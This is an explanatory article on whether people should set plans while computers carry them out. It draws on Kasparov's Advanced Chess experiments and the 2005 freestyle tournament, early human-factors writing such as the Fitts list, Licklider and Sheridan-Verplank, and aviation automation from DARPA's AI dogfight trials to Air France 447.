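# Strategy and tactics in human-machine partnership: should people set the plans and computers carry them out?

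## What counts as strategy and what counts as tactics

In human-machine teaming, a person and a computer system jointly produce one decision or result. Examples include a pilot with an autopilot and a chess player who consults an engine, a program that chooses or evaluates moves. A popular way to divide the work is to have the person choose the plan and the computer carry it out. Garry Kasparov, world chess champion from 1985 to 2000, gave the best-known version of this idea in 2010, after experiments with Advanced Chess, a format that lets each player use a computer during the game. Air forces have adopted a similar division for pilots and the autonomous aircraft that fly with them. Formula 1 teams partly reverse it, since their software helps plan the race and a person drives the car. Critics reply that the division is temporary and that machines will take over planning as they improve.

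Much of the disagreement turns on two words, strategy and tactics, that people use loosely.

### Goals, strategies and tactics

A goal is the outcome someone wants. Strategy is the choice of a plan for reaching it: which intermediate aims to pursue, in what order and with what resources. Tactics are the short-range choices and calculations that carry out the plan or meet an immediate threat.

A chess ending shows all of them at once. White has a king on d4 and pawns on a4, g3 and h4. Black has a king on d6 and pawns on g6 and h5. (From White's side of the board, the letters run left to right and the numbers count upward.) White moves first, and the goal is to win. A good strategy is to use the a-pawn as bait. If White pushes it, Black's king must leave the centre to stop it from reaching the far edge and becoming a queen, and White's king can walk over to Black's two unguarded pawns. The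 tactics consist of counting moves. After the pawn moves to a5, Black's king needs three moves to capture it. White's king, going by way of e5 and f6, takes the first black pawn on its third move and the second on its fourth. White then has two pawns, and Black's king is too far away to stop one of them from becoming a queen.

White could also have kept the king beside the a-pawn and tried to escort it to promotion. Choosing between these two plans is strategy, but nobody can choose well without counting some moves. In *How Life Imitates Chess*, Kasparov and Greengard (2007) use the headings "Tactics must be guided by strategy" and "Good strategy can fail with bad tactics" to describe how strategy and tactics depend on each other.

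The same distinctions apply to refitting a kitchen. The goal is a working kitchen by September for a fixed sum. The strategy is to do the wiring and plumbing first, lay the floor last, and save on appliances to afford a better worktop. Ringing round for a replacement when the plasterer cancels is tactics. Finishing the wiring before the plastering is one step in the owner's plan, but for the electrician it is the goal, and it needs its own plan, which might set out which circuits to cut first so that the fridge keeps running.

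Strategy and tactics are levels of planning, and the same task can be at different levels for different people. A general who wants to cross a river may treat the capture of one bridge as a tactical detail, but the platoon leader who has to capture it needs a strategy. Kasparov's first championship match, in 1984, also had levels. Trailing Anatoly Karpov by four losses to none in a match to six wins, he changed his strategy for the whole match. He took fewer risks, waited, and tried to wear Karpov down. Seventeen draws followed. Each of those games was a small step in the plan for the match, but it also needed a plan of its own, supported by calculations. Machine-learning researchers have described such nested levels mathematically.

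The popular answer, that people do strategy and machines do tactics, can't be tested until we specify where strategy ends and tactics begin. Suppose a program takes over choosing the route for a journey. A defender of the division can reply that the route was only ever tactics, and that the real strategy lies in choosing the destination. Sometimes that reply is fair. But if it is always available, no advance in machines could count against the division. A person who only names the destination sets the goal but leaves the strategy to the program.

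### Three claims that the debate often merges

People who defend human planning may be making any of three claims. The descriptive claim is that people plan better than machines. The predictive claim is that they will continue to. The normative claim is that people should keep the planning role regardless of who is better at it.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. A fair contest can settle the descriptive claim, but only for the machines that took part. The predictive claim needs a reason why the gap will last, such as a kind of thinking that machines cannot acquire. The normative claim rests on considerations like responsibility and control, and no contest could refute it. Someone can consistently believe that a program would draw up a better city budget than the council and still want the council to do it, because voters can remove a council. Conversely, a firm might think its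 managers plan better than any software and still hand over the planning to save money.

Kasparov has made more than one of these claims. A heading in the 2007 book, "Man plus machine is stronger than either", is descriptive. In a 2021 foreword, he wrote of the challenge of "keeping humans centred as our machines became ever more powerful". That is closer to the normative claim, and it would still apply even if the heading were no longer true.

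### Early statements of the division

The idea of sorting work by what people and machines each do best is much older than computer-assisted chess. In the summer of 1950 ten psychologists, led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, met to plan research for the American board that was developing a new air-traffic-control system. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, drew up a list that engineers still cite. Humans, they concluded, appeared to surpass the machines of the day in six abilities:

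- detecting small amounts of light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising and using flexible procedures
- storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgment

Machines appeared to be better in five:

- responding quickly and applying great force smoothly
- performing repetitive, routine tasks
- storing information briefly and then erasing it completely
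- reasoning deductively, including computation
- doing many different things at once

Later writers called this the MABA-MABA list, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

The list gives only limited support to the idea that people should handle strategy and machines should handle tactics. Planning is in neither column, although the 1951 report elsewhere includes it among the mental functions that people would keep in a semi-automatic system. The entries are abilities, and the same ability can be needed for both strategy and tactics. Spotting a faint light is a clearly tactical task, but it is in the human column. Deduction is in the machine column, but it is as useful for choosing a plan as for carrying one out.

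Fitts and colleagues also confined themselves to the descriptive claim. They wrote of "present-day machines" and warned that they could not foresee future ones. The caution was justified. In 1951 they said nobody had built a machine that reasons inductively, drawing general principles from a mass of cases. By 2017 the program AlphaZero was working out its own chess values from millions of games against itself, as Kasparov recounts in his 2021 foreword.

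A person who sets the plan and lets a machine carry it out will spend much of the time watching, and the ten psychologists warned that people are poor at watching. They become bored and inattentive, and in an emergency they may not know enough about the situation to take over. The group therefore proposed instead that "machines should monitor men", and suggested equipment that would make it impossible for anyone to assign two aircraft to the same block of airspace. Railways already worked in roughly this way, with men keeping the traffic moving and mostly automatic equipment guarding against collisions. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, expected readers to dispute the point and said that research could settle it.

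A division much closer to the modern one came nine years later from the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. He had kept a record of his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He once spent several hours converting six sets of experimental results into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they meant. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed that computers take over this preparatory work. People would set the goals, formulate hypotheses, determine the criteria, judge the results and handle very improbable situations. Computers would do the routine work in between: plotting, simulating, testing models against data, and making elementary evaluations of suggested courses of action where statistical analysis was possible.

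Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much military thinking before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

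A few pages after describing this division of labour, Licklider explained how planning might shift from people to computers. In 1960 a programmer had to specify every step a computer would take, but an instruction to a person usually names a goal and leaves the steps open. People don't usually set out from Boston for Los Angeles with a detailed specification of the route, for example. Licklider expected computers to learn to work from goals too, and to devise their own procedures for reaching them. Someone who gives a machine only the destination also hands over the choice of route, which is strategy in the sense defined above.

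The third early statement came from engineers working on remote-controlled vehicles for the sea floor. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how a human operator should control such a vehicle, with its sensors and mechanical arms, at different degrees of automation. They preferred supervisory control, in which a person sets aims and monitors while automation does the moment-to-moment work. For example, an operator might teach an arm once how to turn a nut, pull, test whether the nut has come free, and repeat. A single button then starts the sequence. The operator still decides which nuts to remove and can take back direct control at any point.

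Sheridan and Verplank also set out a scale of ten levels, which engineers have used and revised ever since. In paraphrase it runs as follows:

1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to execute.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not take it.
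5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and then has to report what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether to report.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report.

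The scale measures who decides and who can intervene, not how large the decision is. A thermostat that switches on a boiler without notifying anyone ranks high on the scale but makes only trivial choices, while a program that proposes a company's five-year plan to its directors ranks no higher than level three. An undersea operator might work at level one when choosing which wreck to search and at level seven when moving the arm. "More automation" can therefore mean either that the machine acts with less supervision or that it makes larger decisions.

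### The objection that automation changes the work

All three schemes lend themselves to a procedure in which a designer lists the tasks, compares person and machine on each, and assigns every task to the better performer. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argued that this procedure cannot make people and automation work well together. It rests on substitution, the assumption that a machine can take over one task while the rest of the work stays the same. In their view, the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They wanted designers to ask "How do we make them get along together?" instead of asking who does what.

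Fitts and colleagues knew in 1951 that equipment changes the work around it, though their two columns of human and machine strengths had no place to record this. Their report describes how most air-route control centres had installed new boards for tracking flights, whose layout kept assistants from seeing what the controller was doing. The controller's task stayed the same, but assistants could no longer help with much of it or learn the job by watching, so the authorities faced the prospect of opening special schools for controllers. The report also notes that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose skill in manual control. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) later made this the centre of an argument about industrial plants. Bainbridge argued that automation may expand the problems with the human operator that designers meant to eliminate, because the operator is usually left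 responsible for whatever goes wrong.

*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* defends the list using standards from the philosophy of science, and finds that it meets six of them, including plausibility and explanatory adequacy. This is a fair defence of the list as a rough summary of differences between people and machines, but a weaker defence of it as a design method, which is what Dekker and Woods criticised. Their objection still has supporters. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites them for the view that work with autonomous agents needs more than a division by "who does what", and recommends that designers also consider trust and cooperation.

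The objection applies especially to human planning. In the pawn ending above, White's plan was sound only because the king arrived in time, which White knew from counting moves. A player who leaves all such counting to an engine may, after some years, become worse at judging which plans can work. A test that found people to be the better planners before they started using the engine would then be weak evidence of how well they plan once they depend on it.

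## Kasparov's case for human plans and machine calculation

Computers overtook people at chess during Kasparov's years at the top. In Hamburg in 1985 he played 32 chess computers at once and beat them all. In 1997 he lost a match to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer that searched about 200 million positions a second. By 2010 a $50 program for a home PC could easily beat most grandmasters, the holders of the game's highest title. Kasparov told this history in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), an essay for the New York Review of Books, and argued that people still had something to add.

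### The argument

Kasparov starts from Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In Kasparov's version, computers are good at what people are bad at, and vice versa. In chess, machines are good at calculation. An engine turns the features of a position into numbers, searches millions or billions of continuations, and picks the move that leads to the best total.

Kasparov thinks the human strength is judgment. In human chess, he writes, judging a handful of moves correctly matters far more than looking further and further ahead. One of his own games shows both this strength and the human weakness in calculation. At a tournament in the Netherlands in 1999, he sacrificed heavily for an attack against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, after picturing the winning position fifteen moves ahead. His intuition was right and the attack won, but later analysis showed that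 he had missed a shorter win.

A player with an engine at hand can see the consequences of each move they are considering, including replies they might have overlooked, so tactical blunders disappear. The player can then put the effort that calculation used to take into strategic planning. Since the opponent has the same protection, Kasparov thought creativity would matter even more than usual. The engine works partly as a safety check on the person, which is the arrangement Fitts and colleagues preferred in 1951.

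Few people would dispute that an engine prevents blunders, but it is less certain that it frees the player to plan, because planning depends on calculation, as the pawn ending in the previous section showed. Kasparov's conclusion also requires complementarity, meaning that the team does better than its best member would alone. For that, the person's plans must sometimes be better than what the engine would play alone, and the person must be able to tell when, because overriding a good engine at the wrong moments makes the team weaker than the engine.

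In 2010 Kasparov had reason to think that chess engines could not plan. He described them as brute-force programs built on ideas from the 1960s and 1970s, and he regretted that programmers had stopped trying to build one that thought, or at least learned, like a person. AlphaZero, which taught itself to play, did not appear until 2017.

### The match in León

Kasparov first tried the idea in June 1998, in a six-game match against Topalov in León, Spain. Each player had an hour per game and a PC running the engine Fritz 5. They could also consult a database of about a million past games, but only in the third and fourth games.

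A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. In León, where they played with computers, they drew 3–3. Kasparov attributed this to the machine cancelling out his advantage in calculating tactics.

Two short matches are weak evidence that computers narrowed the gap between Kasparov and Topalov. If Kasparov had a 70 per cent chance of winning any game, with or without computers, and no games were drawn, he would win four games out of four about 24 per cent of the time. He would fail to come out ahead over six games about 26 per cent of the time, and both would happen about 6 per cent of the time. Draws, which are common at this level, would make the combination rarer. So the computers probably narrowed the gap, but chance could have produced much of the change.

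The result also doesn't fit well with the argument it was meant to support. If the engines took care of tactics and left the strategy to the players, the better strategist should have won. Either the two men were about equal as planners, or planning mattered less than Kasparov hoped, or the format gave them too little chance to plan. Kasparov pointed to the format, writing that the games were far from perfect because the players had little time to consult their machines.

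The match also could not show that a team is stronger than a computer, since no computer played alone. But León could show whether people still made a difference when both sides had the same machine. Viswanathan Anand of India won the next three León events, from 1999 to 2001, which is some evidence that they did.

### The freestyle tournament of 2005

Some computers played without human partners in the tournament that Kasparov treats as his main evidence. It was a freestyle event, open to any mix of people and machines, held in May and June 2005 on Playchess, an internet server run by the German company ChessBase. Its sponsor, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, was also developing Hydra, a chess supercomputer that could examine about 150 million positions a second.

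ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) describes the field. A qualifying round drew 48 entrants from twenty countries. Eleven of them went through to the main event, where they met grandmasters, international masters (the next title down) and leading computer teams. Each side had an hour per game plus fifteen seconds a move. After eight rounds the best eight of the 43 starters moved on to knockout matches of four games each. The entries that matter most for Kasparov's argument did as follows:

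| Entry | Who or what was playing | Score in the main event | Knockout stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZackS | Two amateurs with three PCs | 6.5 out of 8 | Won the tournament |
| V_Dobrov | Grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, a colleague and computers | 5.5 out of 8 | Lost the final |
| Tank1 | Grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev and a computer | 5.5 out of 8 | Third place |
| Dieb Fritz | A four-processor server, playing alone | 5 out of 8 | Lost in the quarter-finals |
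| Ares01 | Hydra with 32 processors and some human intervention | 4 out of 8 | Did not qualify |
| Zor_Champ | Hydra with 16 processors, playing alone | 3.5 out of 8 | Did not qualify |

Kasparov read the early rounds as a victory for human-machine teams. He wrote that Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop: "Human strategic guidance combined with the tactical acuity of a computer was ..." ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) agreed, noting that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. Konstantin Orfenov, an English entrant who finished 27th, came to the same view from his own games. He wrote that engines find things by brute force, while grandmasters see "obvious" moves at once.

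The count of quarter-finalists is weaker evidence than it seems. About 32 of the 43 starters entered the main event directly, as titled players or invited computer teams. If most of those 32 held titles, titled players took six of the eight places while making up close to the same share of the field.

Hydra's failure is also hard to interpret. Its two versions finished half a point apart, and the one with human help had twice as many processors, so their results don't show how much the help mattered. The Hydra team had installed the larger version only two days before the start and had not fully tested it. Hydra was still a strong player. Two days after the final, it began a match against Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world and playing without a computer, and beat him 5½ to ½. The following April, it won the second tournament in the series.

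The best evidence for human strategy is one game from the quarter-finals, in which Kosyrev, on the weaker hardware, beat Dieb Fritz. On move seventeen, Dieb Fritz advanced a pawn and left two of its pawns fixed on dark squares, where they blocked its dark-squared bishop. Kosyrev exchanged pieces until little remained but his knight and that bishop, then captured both pawns and won. Dieter Steinwender, who annotated the game for ChessBase, wondered whether Kosyrev had already foreseen this ending at move seventeen. If so, he reasoned, the idea must have come from a person, because computers could not make such long-term plans.

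The moves give some reason to doubt this. Kosyrev offered a draw on move eighteen, which would be odd if he had just seen a way to reach a winning ending. He may have felt that the bishop would be a lasting weakness without having a definite plan to exploit it. That kind of judgment is still valuable, and it fits Kasparov's picture of human strength, but it is not a strategy running from move seventeen to the end.

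### How the amateurs won

The winners were Steven Cramton, a 28-year-old school soccer coach, and Zackary Stephen, a 24-year-old database administrator with a master's degree in statistics, both from New Hampshire. Both had modest ratings, 1685 for Cramton and either 1381 or 1398 for Stephen, depending on the ChessBase report. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) noted that some of the grandmasters they faced were rated about 1,000 points higher. Under the Elo system, which chess uses to predict results from ratings, a player that far below an opponent is expected to score roughly one point in every 300 games.

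They had kept their names secret during the event so that opponents would take them seriously, and there were rumours that Kasparov was behind their play. He denied it and joked that even help from the devil would probably be within the rules.

Their own account appeared three days after the final, in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary PCs and relied mainly on two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. For each move they listed candidates, usually three or fewer, drawn from their own experience or from moves the engines agreed on. Each of them then explored different lines. When one of them found something strong, they examined it together and compared the engines' evaluations.

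They listed their strengths as opening preparation, knowledge of databases, and close familiarity with how each engine evaluated particular types of position. Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on Playchess, and he told ChessBase during the tournament that this was his main qualification.

The pair also said they could overcome the horizon effect, which they considered the major weakness of nearly all chess programs. An engine searches to a certain depth and then applies its evaluation function, the part of the program that scores a position without looking further. A disaster one move beyond that depth does not affect the score. An engine may play pointless delaying moves because they push the disaster beyond the search depth.

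A person can extend an engine's search by playing out a promising line on the screen and restarting the search at the end of it. Suppose an engine searches 18 plies, a ply being one move by one side. If the operator enters ten plies and starts again, the analysis of that line reaches 28. Even if each extra ply only doubled the work, the engine would need about a thousand times as long to get that deep from the original position. The operator neglects other lines to gain this depth, so the choice of line matters a great deal.

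In the decisive third game of the final, for example, the pair switched to a different opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games, because Dobrov had steered the first game into a line for which they had no good answer. They also chose a less precise move order because they guessed, correctly, that it would tempt Dobrov, who did not usually play this defence, into the line they had studied. On move sixteen they pushed a pawn instead of making the retreat given in opening books, an idea Stephen had found months earlier in a correspondence game. They inferred from Dobrov's slow replies that he was unprepared.

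At move 23 almost every engine recommended a quiet pawn move. Cramton and Stephen moved their queen instead. They thought Dobrov's only sensible plan was to advance his centre pawns, and their queen move would force him to reposition his own queen first. They played the pawn move one turn later. They used their time advantage to work out which plans succeeded in the position. Dobrov resigned on move 58.

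Something similar had happened in their quarter-final against Jörg Blauert, an international master with a computer. At one point the engines on spectators' screens all recommended moving a rook to the e-file. The pair played a different rook move and moved a rook to the e-file three turns later, when that move was much stronger. It is less clear here whether the idea came from a person or from a deeper search.

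### Strategy or process?

The amateurs' victory is a problem for the claim about strategic guidance. If people contribute strategy and engines supply the tactics, the best strategists should make the best partners. Cramton and Stephen understood much less about chess strategy than the grandmasters they beat, and their hardware was ordinary.

Kasparov saw the problem, and it led him to his best-known conclusion. He wrote that the pair's skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions had outweighed both the grandmasters' understanding of chess and other teams' computing power. He ranked "Weak human + machine + better process" above a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, above a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

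He connected this with his view that people misunderstand talent. He argued that the ability to work hard for days without losing focus is also a talent, and that people can improve by studying how they make decisions, much as a better algorithm makes the same computer play better.

This differs from his claim a paragraph earlier. If people add skill in running the analysis, rather than chess strategy, then experienced operators should win instead of grandmasters with engines. The final favours this second claim, but only narrowly, since the pair won one game and drew three. Their earlier results are harder to put down to luck, because they had scored 12½ out of 15 in the qualifier and the main event, finishing a full point clear of the field both times. ChessBase reported that Cramton also reached the final of a later tournament in the series, under a different name.

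"Better process" is still a loose explanation, because unless we can describe a good process independently of the result, it means only that the winners must have done something right. Cramton and Stephen described theirs in some detail, but most of the other leading entrants were unwilling to reveal their methods during the event. Kasparov therefore had little basis for calling the grandmasters' process inferior, except that they lost. The grandmasters may have compared engines just as carefully but prepared their openings less well. A proper test would vary chess strength and experience with engines separately, for instance by giving some grandmasters several thousand practice games with engines and others none.

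One could defend the original division by saying that directing engines is itself strategy, and this argument has some merit. The pair wanted to find a good move in limited time, and they had to choose which candidate moves to examine, which engine to trust in a given type of position, and when to stop. Those are choices about intermediate aims, order and resources, so they count as strategy by the definition used here.

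But this is strategy for finding moves, and Kasparov had been talking about strategy for winning the game. He said that engines freed the player to plan on the board, which is what a grandmaster does best. His statement is consistent with the amateurs' victory only if we change its meaning so that "strategy" also covers managing engines. A firm that believed his original statement would pair its software with its most experienced planners, while one that believed the broader version would choose the people who knew the software best.

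The winners' account does not fit entirely under strategy or tactics. Setting an opening trap for a particular opponent and holding back a pawn move to frustrate his plan are both strategy in the ordinary sense. Weak players can sometimes find good plans, especially when engines show them which plans fail. The tournament is fair evidence that people improved on the engines of 2005, but much weaker evidence that they did so mainly by supplying strategy.

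### Kasparov's later views

Since 2010 Kasparov has continued to believe in human-machine partnership, but he has described the human's role in different ways. In 2017 he was still confident that a team with the right operator could beat the strongest computers. In an interview that year, Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*, he said that people playing alone lose to machines because machines have a "steady hand", while people cannot stay vigilant enough, even if they understand chess equally well. He told Fortune (2018) that a computer does not have to be perfect, only to make fewer mistakes than its opponent.

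By 2020 Kasparov saw only a small role for the human. In Wired's *Garry Kasparov Has Made Peace With AI* (2020), he said that in radiology he would rather see a powerful AI system used by an experienced nurse than by a top professor. The nurse would understand that a person "must add only a little bit", whereas the professor would want to challenge the machine and would spoil the collaboration. This develops the lesson of the 2005 tournament but leaves little of the argument from León, because the person no longer supplies a superior plan, and someone with strong plans of their own may be the wrong partner.

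In MIT Technology Review's *I Was There When AI Mastered Chess* (2022), Kasparov still called Advanced Chess a true model for many kinds of collaboration with AI. He compared AI to a telescope, which extends our sight but leaves us to decide where to point it.

His book *Deep Thinking* (2017) offers a reason to expect that people will keep a role. Skai.gr's *Ο Γκάρι Κασπάροφ για όσα δεν καταλαβαίνουν οι οραματιστές της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* (2026), a Greek version of a Washington Post interview, opens with the journalist Damir Marusic summarising the book's thesis that human and machine intelligence differ in kind, not just in degree. When Marusic asked whether recent progress had changed his mind, Kasparov replied that the previous six months had increasingly confirmed his view. If the thesis is right, it could explain the lasting gap that the predictive claim depends on.

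The examples Kasparov gave do not show that planning belongs to humans. In the interview excerpts that Friedel (2026) published in August in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, Kasparov restates Moravec's paradox by contrasting computation and chess, which turned out to be relatively easy for machines, with walking, recognising a face or picking up an object, which a toddler does without effort. In 2010 he had used the paradox to divide the work within chess, giving calculation to the machine and planning to the person. The 2026 version gives the machine all of chess, including strategy. It leaves perception and movement to people, although many phones can now recognise their owner's face.

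Elsewhere in the excerpts Kasparov calls the machine "an amplifier" of good and bad, and says the danger comes from the people who use it. In his latest essay, *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I’m Still Rooting for AI*, published on 17 September, Kasparov (2026) asks democratic leaders to offer a positive vision for AI, as American leaders once did for the moon landing. He wants societies to enjoy its benefits without losing "the habits of thought that make us capable citizens of a democracy". This is a normative claim, more about goals than strategy. Someone has to choose the goals, but a machine could still do all the planning.

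## How aviation divides command from flying

Airlines adopted a version of Kasparov's division long before he described it. On a modern airliner, the crew decide where the aircraft should go, and automatic systems work out the details and move the controls. The US Air Force wants a similar division for fighter pilots, who would command several uncrewed aircraft as well as their own. Psychologists have tested pilots' skills for more than fifty years, so there is unusually good evidence on how handing over the flying affects people.

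### The airliner

In the cockpits described in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), the pilots enter the route into a flight management computer before take-off. They enter it as a list of waypoints (fixed points along the way) with courses, altitudes and speeds. The computer calculates bearings, distances, times and fuel. In flight it tracks the aircraft's position, detects when it has reached a waypoint and directs it to the next. A flight director works out which control movements will keep the aircraft on the path, and the autopilot and autothrottle make them. Another system monitors for failures and recommends remedies for many of them.

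Suppose a line of storms lies across the route. The crew might go round it to the north or south, or land early and wait. Each option trades time and fuel against risk, so choosing among them is strategy. Once the crew have programmed a detour, the computer and autopilot carry it out. But the crew need the computer's fuel figures to know which detours the plane has enough fuel for, just as White needed to count moves in the pawn ending.

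This is supervisory control, and the crew is supposed to supervise actively. When the computer calculates a new point for starting the descent, airlines expect the crew to check it with a rough calculation of their own. When the aircraft takes up a new course, the crew should check the course against a chart.

### The levels of Air Combat Evolution

In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. In DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), programme manager Dan Javorsek described a future in which AI handles the split-second manoeuvres of a close-range fight while the pilot directs large numbers of uncrewed aircraft.

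DARPA expected such fights, known as dogfights, to be rare in future, but chose them as a test because they have a clear objective and a measurable outcome, and the physics of the aircraft limits what either side can do. Air forces also teach dogfighting to every new fighter pilot as a trial of skill and trust, and DARPA thought pilots who had seen software pass the same trial would be more willing to rely on it.

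DARPA's *ACE* sets out a hierarchy of decisions. From the top, it runs roughly as follows:

- developing an overall strategy for the engagement
- selecting targets and ranking them
- choosing the best weapon or other effect for each target
- engagement tactics
- the details of how each aircraft manoeuvres

A human may make the first three kinds of decision, and software handles the last two. For example, a pilot leading four uncrewed aircraft against two bombers and their fighter escort might use two of the aircraft to lure the escort away and send the other two after the bombers. The pilot would then choose which bomber to attack first and whether to use a missile or jam its radar. The software would decide how hard to turn, when to climb and how to get into a firing position.

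The first two levels are strategy in the sense used here, since they set the intermediate aims and their order. Choosing a weapon is harder to classify. It commits resources, which is part of strategy, but for a commander with a hundred targets it is a detail of execution.

Kasparov argued for human strategy because he thought people were better at planning. DARPA's argument for this hierarchy was that software reacts faster, and that a pilot who no longer has to fly every second can attend to the wider battle. That argument would hold even if people were mediocre planners, because somebody has to direct the other aircraft and the pilot now has time to do it. It would no longer hold once software could direct them too. In the hierarchy, the higher functions "may be performed by a human", which leaves room for software to perform them instead.

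### Evidence on the machine's half

DARPA's first test was a simulated contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, held in three rounds between October 2019 and August 2020. Developers entered programs that fought one another, and the champion then fought a human pilot. Heron Systems won with a very aggressive program. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* gives its record against other programs as 213 kills and 16 losses.

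On 20 August 2020 Heron's program won all five dogfights against an F-16 pilot known publicly only by the call sign "Banger" (DARPA, 2020). Banger had watched the earlier rounds and tried evasive manoeuvres to counter the program's attacks. He avoided a quick defeat but never fired a shot. If the program and Banger had been evenly matched, it would have won all five about 3 per cent of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

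The conditions favoured the software, however. Banger flew with a joystick and a virtual-reality headset, and Fortune (2020) described the simulated gun as essentially a laser beam. A beam hits instantly, so it rewards exact pointing more than a real gun does. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) adds that the programs had perfect information about the fight, which the organisers could only partly reproduce for Banger and a real fight would be unlikely to provide. Every bout was one against one, within visual range and with guns only. During the live broadcast, DARPA officials said that AI still had a long way to go before pilots would be ready to hand over the controls in combat (Breaking Defense, 2020).

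The next tests used a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. In December 2022, developers loaded their software into the X-62A, and the software controlled it on several flights, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The aircraft had made 21 test flights for the programme by September 2023. Engineers reprogrammed the software almost daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of code, according to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*.

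In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. This was the first dogfight between AI and a human pilot in real aircraft, according to Daleo's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. In a DARPA video quoted by The Washington Times (2024), an officer at the test pilot school said the team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with the aircraft meeting nose to nose. The software had to follow safety rules that nobody had taught Heron's program in 2020. DARPA continued the demonstrations in 2024, and on 2 May Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the front seat.

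*US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024) reports that officials said the software had performed well but declined to say how often it had beaten the human pilot. They said the flights were meant to show that they could test such software safely. The flights are good evidence that software can fly a real fighter through a dogfight, but without a published score they don't show whether it wins more often than a person.

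Neither set of trials tested the human's role as commander, because with one opponent and one weapon there were no targets to rank or weapons to choose between. A test of ACE's hierarchy would have to compare a pilot commanding several uncrewed aircraft with software commanding the same aircraft.

Even the duel involved some planning, though. Heron's program attacked at once and kept attacking, while Banger tried to survive the first passes, and the program's plan was better. Such plans would be tactics to a squadron commander, but they are strategy to the pilot in the fight, as the bridge was to the platoon leader in the first section.

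### What happens to people who stop flying

A pilot who commands software seldom practises what the software does, but must still know what the aircraft can do, notice when something has gone wrong and sometimes step in. The main objection to dividing command from flying is that people lose the ability to do these things.

Bainbridge set out the objection in detail in 1983, writing mostly about industrial plants. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who used to control a process smoothly may overcorrect and make it swing back and forth. People usually have to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

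Bainbridge made a similar point about knowledge, which matters more for planning. Operators use their knowledge of how the process behaves to devise new strategies for unusual situations. They acquire that knowledge by controlling the process and seeing the results, and they recall it less easily if they rarely use it. They also need a current picture of what is happening. Operators who control a plant by hand may arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to build that picture, but someone who has to take over from automation in an emergency doesn't have that time.

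Watching the automation closely is a limited solution. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where little happened. Checking the computer's decisions is harder still, because the computer makes them faster and takes more factors into account than a person can. The person can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable. If the designers chose a computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how reliable that assessment is.

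Bainbridge also noted that former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of the time. They relied on skills from their earlier work, which later generations would not have. A division of labour could therefore work well for twenty years and then begin to fail without any change in the equipment.

#### Air France 447

The accident people most often cite in support of this argument is the crash of an Air France Airbus A330 into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, on a flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. All 228 people on board died. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its findings in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

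The captain of Air France 447 had left the cockpit, and two copilots were at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, so the readings disagreed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. The pilots then made what BEA investigators, quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), called "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". The aircraft climbed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to give enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the BEA concluded that the crew never realized they were stalling. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

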